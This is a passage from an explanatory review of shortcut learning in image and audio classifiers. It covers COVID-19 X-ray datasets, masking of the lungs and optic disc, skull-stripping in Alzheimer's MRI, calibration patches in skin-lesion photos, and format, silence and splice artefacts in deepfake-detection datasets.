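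They evaluated the network by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen picture from one class a higher score than a randomly chosen picture from the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Size of the black square | COVID-19 or NIH | COVID-19 or CheXpert | COVID-19 or Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 pixels | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.993 |
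| 270 pixels | 0.921 | 0.965 | 0.990 |
| 240 pixels, with contrast and proportions evened out | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.974 |

The visible frame still contained parts of the body, and perhaps the edges of some lungs. A child's shoulders differ from an adult's regardless of how the images are prepared. But the network also separated NIH from CheXpert, two datasets unrelated to COVID-19, with an AUC of 0.999 in the first version of the test. Maguolo and Nanni suspect that it recognised CheXpert by its strong contrast. Evening out the contrast and proportions lowered the score only to 0.990, so the network had other cues too.

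With the largest square, the network assigned only 88 of the 144 COVID-19 pictures to the right collection. The AUC was still high, mainly because the network rarely mistook other pictures for COVID-19. Maguolo and Nanni's explanation is that the COVID-19 pictures came from doctors all over the world and have no common look, while each of the other collections does. A network can therefore label a picture as COVID-19 by elimination, when it does not look like any of the other collections.

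A further experiment supports this. The researchers trained the network to separate the COVID-19 pictures from two of the other collections and tested it on the third, apparently with the centres still black. The AUC was 0.68 on NIH, 0.62 on CheXpert and 0.36 on Kaggle. The network labelled nearly every picture as COVID-19, and it did worst on Kaggle's children's X-rays because they looked least like the non-COVID collections it was trained on.

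Maguolo and Nanni recommend that every study using the repository also report how well a network can identify an image's source without the lungs, as an artefact-only baseline for the whole collection. They also mention that Castiglioni and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting their own images of 250 patients with COVID-19 and 250 people without it. That team's AUC was 0.80 on a separate test set, far below the scores usual at the time.

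In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) looked for the cues that networks used to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, they built a network representative of those in dozens of published studies, trained hundreds of slightly different versions and found that performance dropped on new datasets. They then used methods that highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's decision.

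These parts included the lead markers that show which way the patient was facing. A marker contains no information about the lungs, but its style and position can identify a hospital. It is an edge cue but not a preprocessing artefact, because it was already beside the patient when the X-ray was taken. One of the datasets also contained X-rays cropped from published figures, and cropping does leave a trace of preparation.

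Researchers usually guard against such cues by testing the network on images from another hospital. DeGrave and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to show that a network relies on signs of disease. If both hospitals have the same differences in how they treat COVID-19 patients and other patients, the shortcut will work in both. Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts are bad even for AI* adds that DeGrave and colleagues' results contradict the belief that confounding matters less when the datasets come from similar sources.

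These networks probably harmed few patients, because doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the three researchers worked, reported evidence that several hospitals had installed one of the flawed networks, COVID-Net. It was unclear whether the hospitals used it for treatment or only for research.

### Contrast and sharpness

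Cutting away the borders does not remove every shortcut, and Zhang, Griner and colleagues point out that some remained even in a dataset that contained only the lungs. They suspected contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine, the manufacturer's software and the settings that staff choose. They call these shortcuts intrinsic because disease also appears in an X-ray as differences in contrast and fine detail. Contrast cannot be painted over like a marker, because removing it would destroy the image.

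The researchers trained networks they call shortcut detectives to find out whether a dataset contained these cues. They took 46,894 X-rays of people without any abnormality, divided them at random into two classes, and changed the contrast of every image in one class. They then trained a network to tell the classes apart. Since nobody in either class was ill, the network could learn only the contrast. They trained another network in the same way for sharpness.

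Each detective had to pass two tests before the researchers used it. The first used X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where patients with and without COVID-19 had come to the same hospitals in the same months. A detective should not be able to separate these two groups, and the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56. For the second, the researchers changed the contrast or sharpness of one class in the same images, and the detectives separated the classes perfectly.

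They then applied the detectives to other COVID-19 datasets. On COVIDx, a public dataset released by the team behind COVID-Net, the sharpness detective had an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detective 0.81, although neither had been trained on COVID-19 images. On three datasets that medical institutions had assembled, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

Finally, they trained two networks to detect COVID-19, one on COVIDx and one on the Henry Ford pictures, and tested both on the three medical datasets. UW comes from hospitals in Wisconsin, BIMCV from Spain and MIDRC from many institutions.

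| Trained on | Test pictures from the same dataset | UW | BIMCV | MIDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The COVIDx network classified its own dataset perfectly but was almost useless on other data. The lower AUC of 0.78 held in other hospitals and is close to the 0.80 of Castiglioni and colleagues. An AUC of about 0.8 is probably realistic for networks of that period, and much higher scores should have raised suspicion.

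Contrast and sharpness may not explain the whole collapse. The detectives' scores of 0.81 and 0.84 show that these cues were available in COVIDx, but not whether the COVID-19 network used them, and that network's score of 1.00 suggests that it had other cues as well. File handling may also have contributed. The researchers converted the Henry Ford pictures and the three external datasets from the hospitals' original format in the same way, but only resized the COVIDx pictures. The Henry Ford network was therefore always tested on pictures prepared like those it was trained on, while the COVIDx network was not.

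The contrast detective also separated real X-rays from convincing synthetic ones. Its AUC was 0.05, so it ranked the two classes almost perfectly but in the opposite order to the labels. Adding generated images to one class of a medical dataset could therefore create a new shortcut.

### Hiding the lungs and the optic disc

The pandemic datasets had been combined hastily. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) investigated whether networks also use irrelevant regions in more carefully assembled datasets. They used Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye taken with three cameras, and 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest.

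The networks had to recognise five conditions in the X-rays: an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), pneumonia, collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), air around the lung (pneumothorax) and fluid around the lung (effusion). In the eye photographs, they had to recognise glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for signs of it at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye.

The researchers prepared five versions of each dataset and trained networks on each version:

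- the full picture
- the picture with the lungs or disc blacked out along their outline
- the picture with a black rectangle over the lungs or disc
- only the lungs or disc, cut out along their outline
- only a rectangle containing the lungs or disc

The rectangles matter because they hide the shape of the lungs, which a mask that follows their outline would still show. They don't hide the lungs' overall size.

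Hiding the lungs in the X-rays reduced performance surprisingly little. Networks trained and tested on X-rays with a black rectangle over the lungs had an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple classifier given only the patient's year of birth and sex and the direction of the X-ray had an AUC of 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the margins of the pictures contained more information about the diagnosis than these three facts.

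For all five conditions, networks trained on full pictures also did better on pictures with the lungs removed than on pictures of only the lungs. For atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia, some of their scores on the lungs alone were close to or below chance. Pictures of only the lungs are mostly black and look unlike the training pictures, which probably explains part of this failure. Unfamiliarity explains less of the success without the lungs, because those pictures were unfamiliar too.

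Some of the evidence outside the lungs is legitimate. The heart lies between the lungs, so an outline mask leaves it visible, and fluid can collect beyond the edge of the mask. To find out how much a person could see, the researchers asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to interpret 75 pictures from the five versions. The pictures without lungs included 35 cases of disease, and the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still in view. The test had only one reader, who also had trouble with some full pictures, but the result makes it unlikely that the networks relied only on signs that doctors know.

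It is less clear what the networks used instead. When the researchers highlighted the regions that influenced a network's output for cardiomegaly, they found that it responded to pacemakers as well as to the heart. When the lungs were hidden, the highlighted regions were often at the edges of the picture, where the researchers saw nothing of interest. The networks may have used the padding, a possibility the researchers did not test. They had added black bars to non-square pictures to keep their proportions, and the width of a bar shows the original shape of the picture.

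The researchers also tested their networks on ChestX-ray14, a dataset from another institution. All the test pictures were complete.

| AUC | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Effusion | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on full pictures | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Trained with a rectangle over the lungs | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

For effusion, the score of the network trained without lungs fell from at least 0.85 to 0.58. This drop would be expected if the network had used cues specific to PadChest, but it had also never been given a complete picture. The network trained on full pictures also scored low, which can't be explained in the same way. For atelectasis and pneumothorax, its scores were lower than those achieved within PadChest using only age, sex and viewing direction.

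The eye photographs at first seemed to show a healthy network.

| Eye photographs used for training and testing | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full picture | 0.68 |
| Disc hidden along its outline | 0.58 |
| Disc hidden by a rectangle | 0.44 |
| Only a rectangle containing the disc | 0.64 |
| Only the disc, cut out along its outline | 0.78 |

The networks did best with the disc alone and were close to guessing without it. But they did much better when the disc was cut out along its exact outline than when it was cut out as a rectangle, although the rectangle contained the whole disc and more. An exact outline on a black background makes the size of the disc very easy to measure. Doctors look for glaucoma using the ratio between the disc and the cup, a hollow in its centre, and disc size itself is not a sign of the disease.

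Sourget and colleagues tested this by enlarging the masks for one class only, without retraining the networks. Slightly enlarging the visible area in the glaucoma pictures raised the AUC of the network trained on the disc alone to 1.0. The enlargement also exposed a thin ring of unfamiliar tissue, so size may not be the only reason for the rise, but a network that ignored mask size should not have reacted so strongly. The masks were meant to force the network to use the right region, but they also made a misleading property of that region easier to use.

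If a network still works when the relevant region of an image is hidden, it must be using something else. Good performance on that region alone is harder to interpret, because the network may still be using the wrong property of it.

### Removing the skull from brain scans

Masking raises a similar question in research on Alzheimer's disease, where it is a standard step rather than an experiment. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) captures the whole head in three dimensions. Before training a network, researchers usually apply skull-stripping, in which software estimates the brain's outline and sets everything outside it to zero. This removes the skull, eyes and scalp, and leaves the brain with a sharp artificial border against a black background.

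*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks use this border. It used 990 scans of 159 patients and 990 scans of 201 healthy people from ADNI, a large American research database. The two groups were similar in age and sex. All scans of one person went into the same part of the data, so a network could not score well by recognising people.

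They first aligned each scan to a standard brain by stretching and compressing it locally, then made a second version with the skull removed. They also made a binarised copy of each version, in which each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, was white if it was brighter than a threshold and black otherwise. This removes the difference between grey and white matter but keeps the shapes.

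The researchers used three thresholds, at 13.75%, 27.5% and 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter. With the skull removed, the lowest threshold leaves little more than a solid silhouette of the brain. The two higher thresholds also show the ventricles, fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, and the highest also shows the hippocampus, a region important for memory.

This gave eight versions of the dataset. The researchers trained a small convolutional network on each version up to 30 times, varying the division of the data and the starting weights. They also tested the networks, without retraining, on 759 scans from two Austrian studies. The table gives the average accuracy.

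| Picture | ADNI, skull kept | ADNI, skull removed | Austria, skull kept | Austria, skull removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grey values | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| Black and white, 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% | 52.5% | 58.5% |
| Black and white, 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% | 51.9% | 52.2% |
| Black and white, 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% | 69.5% | about 68% |

Always answering "healthy" would be right 50% of the time on ADNI and 53% of the time on the Austrian scans.

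On ADNI, removing the skull raised accuracy by 10.5 percentage points. Then deleting all the grey values made little difference. A network given almost nothing but the silhouette was right 78.1% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the full brain. Accuracy was stable across the four versions without a skull but ranged from 62.5% to 78.0% across the others, although the paper's summary describes it as stable across all versions.

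Two networks can reach similar accuracy using different image features, so the researchers also compared heatmaps. They made these with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back through its layers and gives each voxel a relevance score for its contribution. In the skull-stripped scans, most of the relevance lay along the boundary of the brain tissue.

Heatmaps from the network trained on silhouettes had a correlation of 0.58 with those from the network trained on full skull-stripped brains. Heatmaps from the networks trained on grey scans with and without the skull had a correlation of only 0.13. The regions the network relied on therefore changed far more when the skull was removed than when the grey values were removed.

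At the higher thresholds, the networks began to use the ventricles and, at 41.25%, the hippocampus. Tinauer and colleagues grouped the heatmaps of the network trained on scans thresholded at 41.25% with the skull left in. One group highlighted parts of the skull, which are not a known sign of Alzheimer's disease, so keeping the skull can also introduce questionable cues.

Tinauer and colleagues conclude that skull-stripping leads networks to take a shortcut. But Alzheimer's disease does shrink the brain. The hippocampus and cortex lose tissue, the ventricles grow, and doctors use measurements of these changes in diagnosis. A network that relies on brain volume may therefore be using a legitimate sign of the disease, even if it ignores the finer tissue changes the researchers would have preferred it to learn.

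The 41.25% scans with the skull in place are the best evidence for this kind of reliance. They had no artificial border and no grey values, yet a network still classified 78.0% of the ADNI scans and 69.5% of the Austrian scans correctly. Much of that accuracy probably came from the size and shape of structures inside the brain, which skull-stripping did not create.

The silhouettes are better evidence for a preprocessing shortcut. At the lowest threshold, removing the skull raised accuracy on ADNI by 15.6 points, although the black-and-white scans showed hardly any structure inside the brain. A real sign of brain shrinkage should have been useful on the Austrian scans too, but the silhouette network was right only 58.5% of the time there. With the original grey values, the benefit of skull-stripping also shrank, from 10.5 points on ADNI to 0.6 points on the Austrian scans.

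Tinauer and colleagues found a possible reason when they counted the voxels in each scan. The counts were similar in ADNI and the Austrian studies before the skull was removed, but differed systematically after the same software had removed it. The estimated outline of a brain depends partly on where the scan comes from, so a network that has learned to use the outline in one dataset may make errors in another.

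But skull-stripping can't be the only cause of the failures in Austria. The network trained on 27.5% scans with the skull in place, which had no artificial border and no shift in voxel counts, still fell from 72.7% to 51.9%, no better than guessing. Black-and-white scans may also transfer badly because scanners differ in brightness, so the same threshold selects different tissue.

In the Austrian data, the healthy people came from a stroke prevention study and the patients from a dementia registry, so source and diagnosis coincide, as they did in the COVID-19 datasets. A network trained on ADNI cannot have learned this difference between sources, but the difference could still raise or lower its accuracy on the Austrian data by accident.

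Removing the skull may also help for the harmless reason that a scan without eyes, neck and scalp contains less irrelevant variation, which makes learning easier with only 360 people. The researchers had also tuned their network's design on skull-stripped scans before using it for all eight versions. To separate the benefit of less variation from the effect of the border, they could have applied the same mask to every aligned scan. This would have removed most of the skull without outlining each brain individually. If accuracy had stayed near 81.6%, the individual border would not have been the reason for the gain.

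So the experiments show convincingly that networks trained on skull-stripped scans rely on the outline and volume of the brain. Part of this reliance is probably a preprocessing shortcut, because the outline was much more useful in the dataset the networks were trained on, but the experiments do not show how large that part is. Tinauer and colleagues suggest reducing the reliance on the outline with training methods that guide a network towards chosen regions, or with scans that measure physical properties of the tissue.

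### Colour patches beside skin lesions

Some cues in medical images come from objects or marks on the patient rather than from cropping, masking or files. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists pen marks in photographs of skin lesions and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. A drain is part of the treatment, so a network that detects drains will recognise patients who have already been diagnosed and may miss the others.

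Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, measured the effect of such a cue in photographs from ISIC, a public archive of skin lesions. Some photographs show a round coloured patch beside the lesion, used to calibrate the camera's colours. In the researchers' selection, a patch appeared beside 46% of the 19,298 benign lesions and none of the 2,506 malignant ones.

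They trained VGG16 on these photographs. It recognised 75.0% of the benign lesions in the test set, but the rate was 99.9% for lesions with a patch and only 53.7% for those without one.

To check whether the patch itself caused this difference, the researchers used another network to paint skin over it. The share of these lesions that VGG16 recognised as benign fell from 99.9% to 78.8%. This was still well above the 53.7% for photographs without patches, so the photographs with patches probably also showed lesions that were easier to classify. Editing the same photographs therefore gave a fairer estimate of the patch's effect than comparing photographs with and without patches, which would have exaggerated it.

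The more dangerous error appeared when the researchers copied patches into photographs of malignant lesions. The network detected 88.6% of the cancers without the patches and 19.1% with them. The researchers had excluded photographs in which the patch covered part of the lesion. Painting skin over the same area instead changed the network's output far less, so the drop came from the patch rather than the skin it covered.

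This shortcut is as strong as any in the COVID-19 datasets, but it arises during acquisition, because someone placed the patch on the skin before taking the photograph. Anyone who still has the original files can undo a careless crop or a badly chosen mask by preparing the data again, but the patch is already in those files.

Nauta and colleagues therefore painted over the patches in the training photographs and trained the network again. It now recognised 99.3% of the benign lesions whose patches they had painted over, compared with 78.8% before. Inserting patches beside malignant lesions still lowered its detection rate from 83.9% to 51.2%, even though it had been retrained without patches. They suspect that the rate fell because the patches were unfamiliar to the network.

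## 2022 to 2026: silence, splices and file formats in datasets of generated media

Medical researchers can keep the hospital from predicting the diagnosis by imaging sick and healthy people on the same machines, but real and generated media can't come from the same source. A photograph comes from a camera and has usually been compressed, uploaded and perhaps resized before it reaches a dataset. A generated picture often comes straight from a program that writes every file in the same size and format. Any trace left by only one of these routes therefore predicts the label.

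Datasets can contain these shortcuts even when the content of their genuine and fake examples is matched. The genuine and fake speech in the 2019 ASVspoof data came from the same collection of speakers, but Müller and colleagues could separate much of it by the length of the silence. Researchers have since found similar differences in video, edited speech, pictures and music.

### A silence shorter than a video frame

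*Circumventing Shortcuts in Audio-visual Deepfake Detection Datasets with Unsupervised Learning* (Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues, 2025) examined two of the most widely used datasets of fake video with sound. The first, FakeAVCeleb, has about 21,000 videos of 500 people. Its creators used three programs to alter faces or lip movements and a fourth to synthesise speech. *AV-Deepfake1M* (2023) describes the second dataset, whose creators replaced, deleted or inserted parts of what people said and left the rest of each video intact.

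The fake clips in both datasets began with 25 to 30 milliseconds of silence, less than one frame at 25 frames per second. Smeu and colleagues classified the clips using only this silence and measured AUCs of 98.4% and 98.2%, meaning that their classifier scored a random fake clip as more likely to be fake than a random real one about 98% of the time.

The altered words in AV-Deepfake1M can come anywhere in a clip, so synthesising them would not obviously put silence at the start. This suggests some step in saving or assembling the fake files added the silence. *DeepFake Doctor* (Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach, 2025) found leading silence in every type of FakeAVCeleb fake that has synthetic sound.

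Klemt and colleagues also measured how much worse a detector performs without the silence. They built a small network with one part for sound and one for pictures, then trained it on every type of fake in FakeAVCeleb except the type used for testing. The most revealing test used real pictures with fake sound, because only the sound, or its fit with the picture, could show that these clips were fake. Some versions of the network classified clips as real or fake, while others had a class for each type of fake. The network received either 16 consecutive frames or 16 frames spread over a longer stretch. The researchers trained each version with both fixed and random starting points; the random ones usually miss the opening silence.

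| Version of the detector | Fixed start, silence kept | Fixed start, silence trimmed | Random start, silence kept | Random start, silence trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real or fake, consecutive frames | 74.26% | 38.67% | 67.09% | 62.95% |
| Types of fake, consecutive frames | 99.98% | 53.69% | 93.87% | 92.62% |
| Real or fake, spread frames | 92.65% | 47.59% | 81.00% | 79.24% |
| Types of fake, spread frames | 99.98% | 96.38% | 99.32% | 98.46% |

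The figures are AUCs, and "trimmed" refers to the test clips. Without the silence, three of the four networks with a fixed start did little better than guessing, or worse. The fourth lost only 3.6 points, and Klemt and colleagues do not explain why. Networks with random starting points lost at most about 4 points. They scored lower than the fixed-start networks with the silence present but higher without it, so the fixed-start networks' apparent advantage came mostly from using the silence as a cue.

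Trimming the silence mattered much less when the picture was fake too. Two older detectors that use only the picture, LipForensics and RealForensics, have AUCs above 99.8% on a random split of FakeAVCeleb, so a nearly perfect score on this dataset doesn't prove that a detector uses the silence. The altered faces are also easy to detect when the same programs made the fakes in the training and test sets.

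DeepSpeak v1, a newer dataset, has a milder form of the problem. Silences of most lengths are about equally common in real and fake clips, but the shortest come mainly from two lip-synchronising programs, Wav2Lip and Retalking. Trimming lowered the AUC on Retalking fakes by 8 to 9 points for networks trained on consecutive frames from a fixed start. Averages over the whole dataset would partly hide this drop because the other programs keep the original sound.

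### Learning from real clips only

Smeu and colleagues' alternative, AVH-Align, is trained only on real clips, so it cannot learn to associate silence with the label "fake". It uses features from AV-HuBERT, a network that other researchers had trained on speech and lip movements, to learn which sound belongs with which moment of the picture. Clips in which the two match poorly get a high fakeness score.

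However, such a detector can find only fakes that disturb the match between lip movements and sound. A program that changes someone's face but preserves the lip movements and the original sound leaves little mismatch. Klemt and colleagues tested AVAD, an earlier detector also trained only on real clips. Its AUC on FakeAVCeleb was 79.16%, and on DeepSpeak v1 it was competitive only when the sound was fake.

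A detector trained on real clips could still be affected by the silence at test time. If the silence delays the rest of the soundtrack, the sound and the lips no longer line up exactly, and an alignment detector might respond to the delay. This is more plausible for methods that train on small delays. *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes* (2026) makes imitation fakes from 50,000 real clips, partly by shifting stretches of sound by 20 to 50 milliseconds. The leading silence in the two datasets falls within that range. Testing such a detector with and without the silence would show whether the silence affects its results.

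The imitation fakes have an advantage over ordinary ones because they come from the same files as the real clips, which lets the researchers control how the two classes differ. But blending and splicing also leave traces, and a detector may learn those traces instead of the mismatch the fakes are meant to represent.

### Joins in partly faked speech

A forger can reverse the meaning of a recording by replacing a few words with a synthetic or recorded substitute, leaving most of the recording genuine. The substitute creates a join at each end. The abrupt cut may cause a click there, and even without one, the background noise, echo, loudness or pitch may change.

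A join is legitimate evidence that a recording has been edited, but a detector that uses joins to decide whether the words are synthetic is relying on a shortcut. A radio editor who cuts out a cough also leaves a join, and a recording that is synthetic from beginning to end may have none. Joins can also mislead a detector of editing if those in the dataset are cruder than the ones a careful forger would make.

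Cai, Wang and Li (2022), in *Waveform Boundary Detection for Partially Spoofed Audio*, trained a network to find the joins themselves. They used data from the 2022 Audio Deep Synthesis Detection (ADD) competition, which counted a recording as partly fake even if the inserted speech was natural. From about 3,000 genuine recordings, they made 35,808 edited ones in three ways:

- replacing one to three words with words from other genuine recordings
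- replacing one to three words with words from synthetic recordings
- repeating words from the same recording

Only the second method adds synthetic speech. Two of the three kinds of training example therefore contained none, so the network had to learn to detect edits. It estimated the probability of a join for every 20 milliseconds of sound, and a recording's score was the average of the four highest probabilities.

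The equal error rate was 3.14% on recordings built from the same source as the training data and 6.58% on the competition's test set, which was built from other data. Another team's detector had a lower error of 4.8% on the test set, but it used a much larger speech model and could not locate the fake words.

Cai and colleagues' main version used features from the speech model wav2vec 2.0. In a matched comparison, replacing them with a spectrogram hardly changed the error on recordings from the familiar source (3.8% against 3.71%), but raised it from 6.64% to 15.76% on the test set. The spectrogram version had evidently learned something specific to its training recordings, possibly the way the words were joined, but the test set also had different speakers and recording conditions.

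*An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio* (2021) describes an attempt to make the joins less obvious in PartialSpoof, another dataset of partly faked speech. Software slid each inserted segment against its neighbours to find where the waveforms matched best, evened out the loudness, and overlapped the ends so that one faded into the other. This should remove most clicks and sudden changes in volume, but it leaves differences in echo or background noise between the two recordings.

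Detectors still rely on the joins in this dataset. *WeDefense* (2026) used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an input that contribute most to a network's decision, on a detector trained on PartialSpoof. The joined parts made the largest relative contribution, as they had in an earlier study. The genuine recordings come unedited from ASVspoof 2019, so a join always indicates a fake. One could test whether the detector also recognises synthetic speech by cutting genuine recordings, rejoining them with the same software and counting how many it labels as fake.

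*WeDefense* also examines the features that another detector produced for recordings from ASVspoof 5. One system in that dataset makes fakes by joining pieces of genuine speech into sentences, and the features of these fakes were mixed in with those of genuine recordings. The detector had not been trained on such fakes. Because joined pieces of real speech are not synthetic, a detector of synthetic speech can miss them, but a detector of joins can catch them.

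Later work deliberately uses joins to help find the fake part. In *Enhancing Partially Spoofed Audio Localization with Boundary-aware Attention Mechanism*, Zhong, Li and Yi (2024) have the network first predict where the joins are. The network then uses these predictions to control how much information passes between neighbouring moments, which helps it separate real speech on one side of a join from fake speech on the other. It decides separately which side is fake, so the join does not have to reveal this. *Localizing Speech Deepfakes Beyond Transitions via Segment-Aware Learning* (2026) focuses instead on the segments between joins.

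### JPEG photographs and PNG fakes

In image datasets, the real and generated pictures are often in different file formats. GenImage, a large dataset for training detectors of generated images, takes its real pictures from ImageNet, which stores them as JPEG files, mostly at a quality setting of 96. Its fakes come from eight generators and are stored as PNG files, a format that loses no detail. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) lists five other datasets with essentially the same difference. The creators of one had converted its real pictures to PNG, but most had been JPEGs first and still had traces of JPEG compression.

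Grommelt and colleagues trained ResNet50 on GenImage in the usual way, one generator at a time, and then compressed the fake test pictures. Even at a high quality setting of 95, many more fakes passed as real. The detector trained on fakes from the generator BigGAN classified all of them as real.

Compression made the detector more likely to classify an image as real even when the image had no traces of generation to destroy. The researchers tested this by compressing real portraits stored as PNG files. The detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney correctly classified 80.45% of the original portraits as real. That figure rose to 94.84% at a compression quality of 95, 98.93% at 90 and 100% at 60.

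Picture size was another cue. Each generator produces pictures of a single size, which ranges from 128 by 128 to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels across generators, while ImageNet's photographs vary in size. ResNet50 receives every picture resized to 224 by 224 pixels, but the resizing leaves traces of the original size. After the researchers matched the compression, the BigGAN detector still made most of its errors on real photographs about as small as BigGAN's pictures. Detectors trained on other generators showed a similar pattern, except where the generator's pictures were about as large as most photographs.

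To remove both cues, the researchers kept only real photographs with a JPEG quality of 96 and sides of about 450 to 550 pixels. They compressed the fakes at the same quality and used equal numbers of real and fake pictures for each kind of object. They could do this only for the three generators that produce 512-by-512-pixel pictures, because ImageNet has too few photographs of the other sizes. The table gives each detector's average accuracy across GenImage's generators. Swin-T is a newer type of image network.

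| Fakes used for training | ResNet50, original data | ResNet50, matched data | Swin-T, original data | Swin-T, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 72.16% | 83.90% | 74.14% | 85.90% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 71.27% | 83.39% | 74.93% | 86.80% |
| Wukong | 71.61% | 80.93% | 73.20% | 84.80% |
| Average | 71.68% | 82.74% | 74.09% | 85.83% |

Accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points although the matched training sets contained less than a quarter as many pictures. The comparison was slightly uneven, because the researchers compressed the fake test pictures for the detectors trained on matched data but evidently not for the original detectors, which could still use the difference in format. That should have helped the original detectors, so the uneven test is unlikely to explain the benefit of matching.

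Matching did not help everywhere, and it lowered accuracy by about 7 points when detectors trained on Stable Diffusion were tested on Wukong. Both generators produce pictures of the same size, so the size cue worked for both and had probably made the original scores too high.

The original detectors did badly on new generators, which is puzzling. Every part of GenImage pairs JPEG photographs with PNG fakes, so a detector that relied only on compression should have done well on all of them. Matching the compression alone made the detectors less sensitive to compression but improved accuracy on uncompressed test data only slightly. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that generators trained on JPEG pictures imitate JPEG traces, so the detectors had learned to tell real traces from one generator's imitation of them. They do not test this. The generators also produce images of different sizes, which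 is a simpler explanation for at least part of the failure.

### Matched pictures and remaining bias

Later researchers match real and generated pictures more closely than GenImage does. *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) describes several ways to do this. One is to search the web for photographs similar to generated pictures. Another is to caption a photograph with software, then give the caption to a generator.

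The closest matches come from passing the photograph itself through part of an image generator. Many generators work on a compact code and use a decoder to turn it into pixels. An encoder can compress a photograph into such a code, and the decoder then produces a copy with the same subject and composition. The copy can also have the same size as the original, so a detector trained on such pairs has few differences to use other than the traces the decoder leaves. According to Ricker and colleagues, detectors trained on matched data do better on new datasets. But a detector trained on copies from one decoder may still fail on generators that leave different traces.

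Ricker and colleagues also wanted to distinguish bias from a mere lack of robustness, since compression can lower a detector's accuracy in either case. They measure how compression changes the score C(x), which runs from 0 for "real" to 1 for "generated":

shift = C(compressed picture) − C(original picture).

If compression only weakens the evidence, scores for real pictures should rise towards 0.5 and scores for fakes should fall towards it, so the two average shifts roughly cancel when added. If the detector has learned compression as a cue, scores for both classes move in the same direction.

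To show this, they trained a classifier three times on the same 800 photographs and 800 matching fakes, changing only the compression. They then tested each version at many quality settings. The overall figure in the table is the absolute value of the sum of the real and fake shifts, averaged across the settings, and can range from 0 to 2.

| Compressed during training | Average shift, real pictures | Average shift, fakes | Overall |
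|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes, at random qualities | +0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Real pictures only, at quality 80 | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Fakes only, at quality 80 | +0.624 | +0.252 | 0.876 |

Compressing the other class instead reversed the direction of the shift, although the pictures were the same. This is clearer evidence of cause than the GenImage results, where the two classes also differed in other ways. An ordinary robustness test, which compresses real and fake pictures equally, gave very similar results for the two biased detectors even though they made opposite errors.

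The overall figure can also be misleading. Suppose a detector searches for traces of generation and labels a picture real if it finds none. Compression that destroys those traces would lower the scores of fake pictures but leave those of real pictures unchanged. The shifts would not cancel, so the measure would indicate bias even though the detector had learned no shortcut. The shift on real pictures is therefore more useful than the overall figure, for the same reason as the test with uncompressed portraits.

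Ricker and colleagues applied their method to six published detectors and found that none was completely unbiased. B-Free, a detector trained on closely matched pictures, was stable under light and moderate JPEG compression but not under shrinking or rotation. Compression lowered AIDE's scores for both real and fake pictures but raised its accuracy on one pair of test datasets, so someone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that compression helped.

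### Eighty-one piano tracks

The same questions arise in *Detecting AI-Generated Piano Music with a Spectrogram CNN*, a 2026 preprint by Bordovský, an independent researcher and composer. For this exploratory experiment, he collected 39 piano tracks from the music generator Suno and 42 human recordings, including some of his own. He cut them into 3,914 three-second segments and trained ResNet-18 to classify their spectrograms. He kept all segments from each track in either the training set or the validation set, so the network could not score well in validation by recognising tracks from training.

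The first network classified well over 90% of the validation segments correctly, sometimes nearly 100%. Bordovský thought this accuracy was too high for three-second piano segments and compared the recordings. Suno's tracks were louder, with an average level of 0.127 against 0.098, and varied less in loudness. They also had almost no energy above about 18,000 Hz, while the human recordings extended to 20,000 Hz or more. Both classes were high-quality MP3 files, so the format did not explain the cutoff.

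Either difference could separate many of the tracks, but the study doesn't show that the network used either one. According to the study's description of the method, the spectrograms stopped at 16,000 Hz, and the software scaled each segment to its own maximum. If Bordovský prepared the first network's data this way, the input excluded the cutoff and most of the difference in overall loudness.

Bordovský then limited all recordings to 16,000 Hz, matched their loudness and trained the network again. Validation accuracy varied between 70.6% and 99.2% over ten passes through the training data and ended at 89.0%. He takes the variation as a sign that the network no longer had a trivial cue. But the validation set had only 17 tracks, so classifying about five of them differently would account for the whole range. The result is too unstable to show how much the matching mattered.

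The human recordings were still brighter, with up to 13 decibels more energy between about 1,000 and 9,000 Hz. The generator may fail to reproduce the bright attack of a piano hammer, which would be a real trace of generation, or the human recordings may have been mastered to sound brighter. Bordovský could have adjusted the spectra until they matched, but he left the difference in because he did not know which explanation was right.

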